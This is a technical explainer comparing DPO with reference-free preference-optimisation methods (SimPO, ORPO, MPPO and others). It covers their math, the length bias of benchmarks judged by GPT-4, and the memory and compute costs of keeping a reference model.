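# Preference optimisation without a reference model, and how point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise objectives compare

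## How language models learn from preferences, and what the reference model does

Preference optimisation is usually the last stage in training a language model, after pretraining on a large body of text and further training on example answers. Developers gather several responses to each of many prompts, use people or other models to judge which responses are better, and then adjust the model to make the better kind more probable.

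The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs two copies of the language model: the policy, which changes during training, and the reference model, which stays frozen as it was before preference training. DPO scores a response by how its probability has changed from the reference model to the policy. Some later methods drop the reference model and compute the score from the policy alone. Methods also differ in whether the loss (the quantity that training minimises) takes in responses one at a time, in pairs, or as a whole ranked set.

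### Likelihood, example answers and preference data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a response, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The same calculation gives a probability for any finished response, whoever wrote it. With x for the prompt, y for the response, |y| for its number of tokens and π_θ for the policy, the likelihood of the response is the product of its token probabilities:

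$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

In practice, researchers use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Since no probability exceeds 1, adding tokens never raises the total. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-likelihood of about −22. A response of 200 such tokens has about −45, even though each token is just as probable. This dependence on length is a problem for any method that uses likelihood as a score.

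Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by raising the log-likelihood of responses that somebody has picked as good, so it provides no information about what a worse response looks like. Comparisons provide that information, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often say which of two responses is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. Each example in the simplest kind of preference dataset contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

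Much of the research on these methods uses a single dataset, UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. That gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four responses to a prompt in view at once so that one standard applied to them. (Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, who trained on the same data, describe ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4 also gave each response an overall rating along with a written critique, which may explain the difference.)

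No human ranked these responses. As a check, Cui and colleagues trained a model on the UltraFeedback scores alone and used it to predict human choices in four other datasets. It was right in 66.8 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The errors come partly from GPT-4's scores, partly from the predicting model and partly from disagreement among the human labellers, but the result suggests that a method can fit UltraFeedback perfectly and still miss what people want fairly often.

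### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

To turn comparisons into a training signal one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses depends on the difference between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

$$\Pr(\text{first preferred})=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

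Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

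Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trained the policy against it by reinforcement learning, a procedure with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov and colleagues begin from the same goal as RLHF, which is to find the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}\big)$$

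The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. Second, without a penalty the policy may produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

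This problem has an exact solution, which mathematicians knew before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

Under this formula, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response's reward is 2β higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e² (about 7.4) times what it was under the reference model. The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every response the model could write, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation, and the formula therefore had little direct use.

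The third step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

so that any reward can be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone and is therefore the same for both responses in a comparison. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy in the place of the optimal one, with y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected, leaves the DPO loss:

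$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, a score that comes out of the language model's own probabilities, and the difference between them is the margin. Training needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses from the policy. Each step raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is near 1 for a pair in badly wrong order and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

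The final formula has no separate KL penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty acts only implicitly, through the reference model in the two ratios. Removing the reference model from the loss therefore also removes this implicit penalty.

### What the reference contributes

DPO normally starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so every probability ratio between them is 1 and every implicit reward is 0. Every pair therefore has the same initial loss, log 2 (about 0.69), no matter how long or unusual its responses are. After that, a pair's loss depends only on how much the policy's probabilities for its two responses have changed from the reference model's.

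The reference's part becomes plainer if one sorts the margin by model instead of by response, which is in effect what Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, does:

$$\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\beta\big(\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The second half never changes during training. It is a fixed offset for each pair, determined by the likelihoods the frozen reference model assigns to the two responses. Computing it takes extra time and, in the usual implementation, extra memory. If the two likelihoods are equal, the offset is zero and the reference model has no influence on that pair. Its influence grows with the difference between them.

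The two responses often start with unequal log-likelihoods because they differ in length. Suppose the chosen response is the 200-token one from the earlier example and the rejected response is the 100-token one. The chosen response then starts about 22 points behind on raw log-likelihood, a gap unrelated to quality, and a loss on raw log-likelihoods would push the model hard to close it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that this forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences and risks degenerate text. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods removes the 22-point gap.

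The reference model does not remove the effect of length entirely. If training raises every token probability in two responses from 0.80 to 0.81, the log-ratio rises by about 2.5 for a 200-token response and about 1.2 for a 100-token one. The starting log-likelihoods cancel, but the changes from training still add up over tokens. Measurements by Meng and colleagues are consistent with this. For models trained in several ways, they computed the rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-likelihood (the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens). The correlation was 0.82 with neither a reference model nor a length correction, 0.59 with DPO, and 0.34 with their own method, which divides by length. They add that the correlation is an imperfect guide to what a model writes, because the DPO models' answers were about as long as those of their own models,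 or slightly shorter.

DPO scores how much a response's likelihood has changed relative to the reference model, so a pair can improve on that measure while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one. Among UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward, Meng and colleagues found that the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood in almost half. They regard this as a mismatch between what DPO trains and what governs generation. It can also be read as the reference comparison working as intended, since DPO's objective doesn't require the preferred response to have the higher raw likelihood.

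How well the reference model serves as a starting point depends on the data. In the derivation, the reference model generates the responses that people compare, but in a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, other models generated them. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a reference on the chosen responses to narrow the gap between the two.

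KTO keeps the reference model but doesn't need paired responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its loss on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each training example is one response labelled desirable or undesirable. Its score is the log-ratio of policy to reference, as in DPO, and the loss compares that score with a baseline, the KL divergence between the two models. The loss on a desirable response falls as its score rises above the baseline, and the loss on an undesirable response falls as its score drops below it. In both cases a logistic curve flattens the effect far from the baseline. A crude change to the whole model that raises a response's probability also raises the baseline, so it doesn't reduce the loss. Measuring the KL divergence properly would require sampling new responses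 throughout training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. Within each small batch, they match every prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatches, and replace a negative average with zero. To run KTO on preference data, they label each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable, so n pairs become 2n examples. They call this a naive assumption, and a rejected response may indeed be perfectly good but worse than the one chosen over it.

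### One response, a pair or a list

The prompt "Why does bread go stale?" might have four answers, A to D, with scores of 9, 8, 5 and 2 out of ten.

Point-wise training treats the four answers as unrelated examples. The target is high for A and low for D, and the loss on C would be the same if the other three answers did not exist. KTO is a point-wise method that uses a yes-or-no label instead of a score. Pair-wise training, which includes DPO, compares two answers at a time and trains the model only to rank the better one higher. Four answers yield six pairs. The scores only determine which answer in each pair is better, so A over B, a near tie, gets the same label as A over D. List-wise training uses all four answers at once and trains the model to match the whole order A, B, C, D, or in some versions only to rank A first. The number of responses per prompt, K, is 4 here, and when K = 2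 the list is a pair.

The choice between point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise training also determines how much of the data a method uses. Xie and colleagues turned UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts into 256,000 single examples for point-wise training and 64,000 lists of four for list-wise training. Their simplest pair-wise version used the top-scoring response and one of the other three, chosen at random, which left out half the responses. Differences in results between the three forms can therefore easily come from differences in the amount of data.

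### The benchmarks and their judges

Most papers in this field compare trained models on one or more of three benchmarks, in which a strong language model, usually a version of GPT-4, marks the answers. The last column of the table comes from Li, Chiang and colleagues' *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which counted the pairs among 20 leading models whose 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap.

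| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Baseline model | Model pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | rates each answer from 1 to 10 | none | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | compares two answers | GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% (length-controlled) |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | compares two answers on a five-point scale | GPT-4-0314 | 87.4% |

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard, so the ranking of the top two benchmarks deserves some caution, but the gap to MT-Bench is too large for that to matter. For MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023) wrote ten questions in each of eight categories and averaged the judge's marks over 160 turns, which is a small sample. They also warned that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between models. When Meng and colleagues trained one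 Llama 3 model with nine different methods, the MT-Bench scores all fell between 6.7 and 7.0, while the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ran from 26.9 to 44.7 per cent. They said such small differences on MT-Bench may be due to chance. The scores also depend on the judge. Their own best method in that setting scored 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 8.0 with GPT-4, so MT-Bench scores from papers that used different judges can't be compared.

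AlpacaEval 2 had a different weakness in that it favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the same GPT-4 model won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The two win rates then become 41.9 and 51.6 per cent, so the correction removes most, but not all, of the effect of length.

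Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical problems, taken from 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. The judge writes its own solution before comparing answers, and sees each pair in both orders. Meng and colleagues report a win rate on Arena-Hard that is not corrected for length. They suspect that it rewards long answers, because one method that sometimes beat theirs wrote responses about 50 per cent longer.

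Zheng and colleagues found that, when neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85 per cent of cases and the experts agreed with each other in 81 per cent. GPT-4's agreement with experts fell to near 70 per cent when the two models were close in quality, as they usually are when two training methods start from the same model. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests judges on hard material, GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard judging prompt scored 56.57 overall. For models trained on UltraFeedback, versions of GPT-4 both scored the training data and judge the benchmarks, so a method that picks up GPT-4's preferences will do well on all three benchmarks whether or not people share those preferences.

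## What removing the reference model saves

A reference model takes up extra memory, because the GPUs used for training hold a second copy of the weights, and extra time, because that copy has to score every response. Xie and colleagues list these drawbacks of DPO first. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of the extra memory and time.

### Memory

Many of these papers train the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Mixed-precision training does most arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't erase small updates. Each trained parameter therefore needs about 16 bytes of memory, compared with 2 bytes for each parameter in the reference model.

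| What the GPUs hold | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| Policy: gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| Policy: 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Policy: Adam's two running averages | 8 | 64 GB |
| **Policy in total** | **16** | **128 GB** |
| **Reference: 16-bit weights** | **2** | **16 GB** |

The reference model never changes, so it needs no gradients or optimiser state. It takes up 16 GB of the 144 GB of memory used, or about 11 per cent. If eight GPUs divide everything evenly, it takes up 2 GB of the 18 GB used on each.

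This count leaves out activations, the intermediate results kept from the forward pass, which computes the model's output, for the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. Including activations reduces the reference model's share of memory, because its forward pass doesn't need to keep any for a backward pass. *Reducing Memory Usage*, a guide to Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, lists among the largest activations the table of next-token scores, which has one entry for every vocabulary item at every position. The defaults in *DPO Trainer*, TRL's documentation for DPO, are 8 pairs per GPU and at most 1,024 tokens per sequence. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, one such table can reach 2.5 billion entries, or 5 GB at two bytes each, which is more than twice the reference model's 2 GB.

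The reference model's share of memory also depends on its numerical precision. TRL loads models in 32-bit form by default, and a 32-bit reference would need 32 GB, or 20 per cent of the total. Hugging Face gives sample code for loading the reference in 8-bit form, which would reduce it to 8 GB, or about 6 per cent, but introduce some rounding error in its likelihoods.

### Time

A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, training the policy on a response takes 3 units and scoring the response with the reference model takes 1. The reference model therefore accounts for about a quarter of the computation.

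Many training programs use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds roughly one more forward pass, so the policy takes 4 units of compute and the reference model's share falls to a fifth. All of TRL's trainers use checkpointing by default.

Meng and colleagues measured the saving by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on eight H100 GPUs, once with an ordinary implementation of DPO and once with SimPO, their own method, which has no reference model. SimPO took roughly 20 per cent less time and used about 10 per cent less peak memory per GPU. Both figures are close to the calculated savings, but they come from one model on one machine, and the memory figure would vary with batch size and response length.

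Saving a fifth of the running time is useful, but other choices can easily outweigh it. Meng and colleagues found that careful tuning was crucial for every method they tried, and SimPO has a constant that DPO lacks, the target margin. Trying three values takes three runs, which together take about 2.4 times as long as one DPO run. Xie and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate for MPPO and count this as a saving in training resources. Hugging Face credits the Liger Kernel, a set of faster GPU routines, with memory reductions of up to 60 per cent. That figure will not hold in every setting, but it is several times the memory saved by removing the reference model.

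### Storing the reference's likelihoods

DPO can get most of the memory saving too. The reference model's log-likelihoods don't change for a fixed dataset, so a program can compute them all before training, save them and remove the model from memory. For 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, this means keeping 128,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte, instead of 16 GB of weights.

Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO can be as memory-efficient as SimPO if the reference model's forward passes run separately from training, though they add that this is not standard practice. TRL offers this as an option, `precompute_ref_log_probs`, but leaves it off by default. The 10 per cent memory saving they report is therefore relative to DPO as people usually run it. Compared with DPO using stored reference likelihoods, the saving is close to zero, so memory is a weak reason to drop the reference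 model when the data are fixed.

Storing the reference model's likelihoods saves less time than memory, since the reference still has to score each response once. With a single pass over the data and recomputed activations, DPO takes 5 units of compute per response whether the reference runs beforehand or during training, and a reference-free method takes 4. With TRL's default of three passes, ordinary DPO takes 15 units, DPO with stored likelihoods 13, and a reference-free method 12. The reference-free method therefore uses 20 per cent less compute than ordinary DPO, but only about 8 per cent less than DPO with stored likelihoods.

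The stored likelihoods do not depend on beta or the learning rate, so developers who tune those settings can reuse them for every run. Over ten single-pass runs, DPO with stored likelihoods uses 41 units of compute per response, compared with 40 for a reference-free method and 50 for ordinary DPO. The scoring pass may also run somewhat faster than the count implies, because it computes no gradients and can therefore use larger batches.

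### Switching off an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to avoid a second copy of the model. It freezes the original weights and trains only a set of small added matrices, called the adapter. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* puts the number of trained parameters at roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of the model's. A new adapter normally has no effect on the output, so the policy starts out identical to the frozen model. That frozen model is the reference DPO needs, and the program can recover it at any time by switching the adapter off.

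PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes a function for this in torchtune, another training library. The function disables every adapter in the network while the program runs the reference's forward pass, then enables them again.

With an adapter 1 per cent of its size, the 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its frozen weights and about 1.3 GB for the 80 million trained parameters. Loading a separate reference model would add another 16 GB and nearly double the total. A second copy therefore increases memory use by the largest proportion in adapter training, which is also where it is easiest to avoid.

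Switching the adapter off saves no time, because the reference's forward pass remains. That pass makes up a larger share of the computation, because the backward pass no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights and takes only about as much computation as one forward pass. The reference therefore accounts for about a third of the total, or a quarter if the program recomputes activations. Developers can reduce that share by storing the likelihoods here as well.

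One complication arises when developers also used an adapter for supervised fine-tuning. Switching off that adapter gives the model from before fine-tuning, which is the wrong reference. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* sets out two efficient remedies:

- Developers can merge the fine-tuned adapter into the base weights and train a fresh adapter on top. This is awkward if the base model is in 4-bit form, because they have to restore it to higher precision before merging and then either compress it again or accept the larger memory use.
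- They can load the fine-tuned adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other frozen as the reference. The extra memory is about the size of one adapter, which in the example is 0.16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

### When the saving is real

Stored reference likelihoods can be reused only while the data and the reference model stay the same. If the policy generates new responses during training, the reference model has to score each one, and a reference-free method saves that forward pass. The saving is a smaller share of training time than with a fixed dataset, because generating the responses also takes time. TRL also doesn't support stored likelihoods for streaming datasets, which it reads piece by piece during training.

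Meng and colleagues describe how some developers train in rounds, replacing the reference model with the latest policy or collecting new pairs at each round. A program can still compute the reference model's likelihoods at the start of a round and then unload the model, so a reference-free method saves time here but little memory.

TRL can also update the reference more frequently, during training. By default, it does this every 512 steps, setting the reference's weights to 60 per cent of the policy's plus 40 per cent of the old reference's. Each update makes stored likelihoods out of date, and TRL does not allow the two options together. Switching off an adapter does not recover the reference either, because the blended model differs from the frozen base. A program that trains this way therefore has to keep the reference's own weights, which take up the full 16 GB.

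TRL does not support stored reference likelihoods together with the Liger Kernel, so a DPO user who wants the kernel's larger reduction in memory has to keep the reference model available during training. A reference-free method avoids this conflict, which is a limitation of the current library rather than of DPO's mathematics.

KTO is a partial exception, because the policy and the reference model also have to score the mismatched prompt-response pairs used for its baseline. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, TRL fixes the order of the examples so that each prompt keeps the same mismatched response. The reference model's likelihoods for these pairs then stay constant too, and users can compute them in advance.

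The policy's likelihoods for the mismatched responses change throughout training, so they can't be stored in advance. Without recomputed activations, KTO takes about 6 units of compute per response: 3 for training the policy, 1 for the reference, and 2 for scoring the mismatched response with both models. Storing the reference model's likelihoods reduces this to 4, compared with 3 for a loss with neither reference nor baseline. Hugging Face also recommends at least four examples per step on each GPU, because smaller batches give a poor estimate of the baseline. This sets a minimum for activation memory, which storing likelihoods doesn't lower.

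### The cost of more responses per prompt

The number of responses per prompt, K, affects training compute more than the reference model does. The program runs each response through the policy once to get its average likelihood. Every term in Xie and colleagues' pair-wise and list-wise losses is a function of these same K likelihoods, so comparing all K(K − 1)/2 pairs adds almost no compute.

The backward pass works the same way. If s_i is the score of response i, the chain rule gives the gradient of any loss on the K scores as

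$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}\,\nabla_\theta s_i$$

The first factor in each term is a single number that sums the effects of all comparisons involving response i. The second factor requires one backward pass through the model for that response, however many comparisons there are. Each prompt therefore needs K forward and K backward passes.

A program that treated each pair as a separate training example would lose this advantage. Every response belongs to K − 1 pairs, so the program would process it K − 1 times.

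| Responses per prompt (K) | Pairs | Responses processed, pairs treated separately | Responses processed, pairs sharing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 16 |

Sharing requires the program to score all K responses before it can compute the loss. The simplest way is to put the responses in one batch, but activation memory then grows with K unless each batch contains fewer prompts. If even one prompt's responses don't fit, the program can score them without keeping activations, compute the K weights, and then process the responses one at a time. This takes one extra forward pass per response.

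Removing the reference model saves the same fraction of compute for long lists as for short lists or pairs, because a list-wise loss that uses a reference needs K reference passes alongside K policy passes. The K reference log-probabilities for each prompt can also be stored, as they can for pairs.

For responses of similar length, one pass over UltraFeedback takes about as much computation for point-wise as for list-wise training, because both process every response once. Xie and colleagues' simplest pair-wise version takes half as much, so when methods are compared after one pass, it has been trained with less computation as well as less data.

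Producing and scoring extra responses also takes resources, though developers have sometimes done this already. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, scored them with a separate model, and trained on only the best and the worst. Training on all five would have taken about 2.5 times as much computation per prompt, but no further generation or scoring.

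## Average likelihood as the reward

Without a reference model, a preference method has to compute its score from the policy's own probabilities. Most of these methods average the log-likelihood over tokens to correct for length. With a(y) for this average log-likelihood and p(y) for the average likelihood,

$$a(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad p(y)=e^{a(y)}=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})^{1/|y|}$$

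For example, response A might have four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, and response B two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. B is more likely overall (0.30 against 0.252), so its summed log-likelihood is higher, at −1.20 against −1.38. A has the higher average likelihood, 0.71 against 0.55, because its typical token is more probable. If A is the chosen response, a loss on summed log-likelihoods initially ranks the pair in the wrong order, while a loss on averages ranks it correctly.

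### From RRHF to SimPO

The idea is slightly older than DPO. *RRHF* (2023) came out a month earlier, and for two responses its loss, as Meng and colleagues write it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm RRHF}=\max\big(0,\;a(y_l)-a(y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It is zero when the chosen response has a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one, and otherwise equals the gap between the two. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, weighted by λ, which still applies when the hinge loss is zero.

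*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), or CPO, uses DPO's logistic loss instead of the hinge and keeps the SFT term. With ℓ(y) for the summed log-likelihood of a response under the policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm CPO}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_w)-\beta\,\ell(y_l)\big)-\lambda\,\ell(y_w)$$

CPO uses summed log-likelihoods, with no correction for length. It comes from machine translation, where the chosen and rejected responses are translations of the same sentence and usually have similar lengths, so omitting the correction probably does less harm there than in open-ended chat. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still uses this loss, with λ = 1.

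*ORPO* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Its loss compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm ORPO}=-a(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) describes ORPO as similar to CPO, since both add an SFT term and need no reference model, but ORPO also averages over length. ORPO uses odds because a plain probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that hasn't yet had supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the chosen response has an average likelihood of 0.7 and the target log-ratio margin is 2. The rejected response's average likelihood then has to fall to 0.09 with a probability ratio, but only to 0.24 with an odds ratio.

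SimPO drops the SFT term and returns to average log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm SimPO}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_w)-\beta\,a(y_l)-\gamma\big)$$

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, credit ORPO with first using average log-likelihood as a reward, but RRHF had used it to rank responses eleven months earlier. SimPO adds a target margin, γ. The loss is log 2 when the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by exactly γ, and it keeps pushing correctly ordered pairs apart until the gap is some way past γ. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With these values, the chosen response's average likelihood must be between 1.2 and 2.1 times the rejected one's to reach the target.

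The target margin also partly replaces the reference model. DPO's offset, which comes from the reference model, differs from pair to pair, while SimPO subtracts the same γ from every pair. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* and argue that γ matters more than β, because β only rescales the gradient. This understates the role of β, which also multiplies the gap in average log-likelihood inside the sigmoid. To meet the target margin, the preferred response therefore needs a lead of γ/β in average log-likelihood.

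### MPPO, SimPER and AlphaPO

Xie and colleagues use the average likelihood itself as MPPO's reward, without taking its logarithm. For one pair, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm MPPO}=-\log\sigma\big(p(y_w)-p(y_l)\big)$$

It has no β, no γ and no SFT term. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove the sigmoid as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm SimPER}=-p(y_w)+p(y_l)$$

SimPER describes p as inverse perplexity. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, equals 1/p, so SimPER's two terms are exactly MPPO's two rewards.

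AlphaPO connects these methods to SimPO through a single formula with an adjustable shape:

$$r_\alpha(y)=\beta\,\frac{1-p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Gupta and colleagues put this reward into SimPO's loss and keep its target margin. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes β log p, which is SimPO's reward. At α = −1 it becomes β(p − 1). The constant cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other, so MPPO's single-pair loss is AlphaPO with α = −1, β = 1 and γ = 0.

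For the example pair, with A as the chosen response, the rewards are as follows.

| Method | Reward | A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, β = 1 | summed log-likelihood | −1.38 | −1.20 | −0.17 |
| RRHF | a | −0.34 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| SimPO, β = 2 | βa | −0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| ORPO | log-odds of p | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| AlphaPO, α = 1, β = 1 | 1 − 1/p | −0.41 | −0.83 | 0.41 |
| MPPO, SimPER | p | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

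CPO is the only method in the table that starts with the pair in the wrong order. RRHF's hinge term is already zero. With γ = 1, SimPO's margin is about half a point short of its target.

All the rewards based on averages rise with p, so they rank any two responses the same way. That may be why Gaikwad's procedure for detecting equivalent objectives puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class. But the rewards differ when used in training losses. If one pair of responses has average likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8 and another has 0.2 and 0.1, ORPO's margin is 0.81 for both pairs and MPPO's is 0.1 for both. SimPO's margin, with β = 2, is 0.24 for the first pair and 1.39 for the second, because it depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is larger in the second pair. SimPO would therefore give more weight to the first pair during training, while ORPO and MPPO would weight the two pairs similarly.

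### How strongly each loss changes the probabilities

The gradients show what these differences do in training. Since p = eᵃ, the chain rule gives ∇p = p∇a. Differentiating SimPO's and MPPO's losses for a single pair gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\rm SimPO}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta a(y_w)+\beta a(y_l)\big)\,\big[\nabla a(y_w)-\nabla a(y_l)\big]$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\rm MPPO}=-\sigma\big(p(y_l)-p(y_w)\big)\,\big[p(y_w)\nabla a(y_w)-p(y_l)\nabla a(y_l)\big]$$

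In both, the sigmoid weights the pair, and the bracketed term raises the chosen response's average log-likelihood while lowering the rejected one's. SimPO applies the same factor to both responses. MPPO multiplies each response's part by that response's average likelihood, p, so the factor for a response with p = 0.1 is one-seventh of the factor for one with p = 0.7. AlphaPO's factor is βp^(−α), which is larger for likely responses when α is negative and for unlikely ones when α is positive. ORPO's preference term has a factor of 1/(1 − p), which becomes very large as p approaches 1.

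For the example pair, the coefficients on the two average log-likelihoods are:

| Method | Push up on A | Push down on B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| ORPO, preference term with λ = 1 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| AlphaPO, α = 1, β = 1, γ = 0 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| SimPER | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MPPO | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Only the ratio within each row is informative, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall size. MPPO and SimPER have the same ratio, which follows directly from their formulas. An average likelihood lies between 0 and 1, so MPPO's margin m always lies between −1 and 1, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line:

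$$-\log\sigma(m)=\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}-\dots$$

At the example's margin of 0.16, the exact loss is 0.616 and the straight-line approximation is 0.613. At the margin's limit of 1, they are 0.31 and 0.19. MPPO's single-pair loss is therefore approximately a constant plus half of SimPER's. The factor of one half makes little difference because Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. MPPO's weight on each pair still varies slightly, from 0.57 to 0.43 as the margin goes from −0.3 to 0.3, while SimPER weights all pairs equally.

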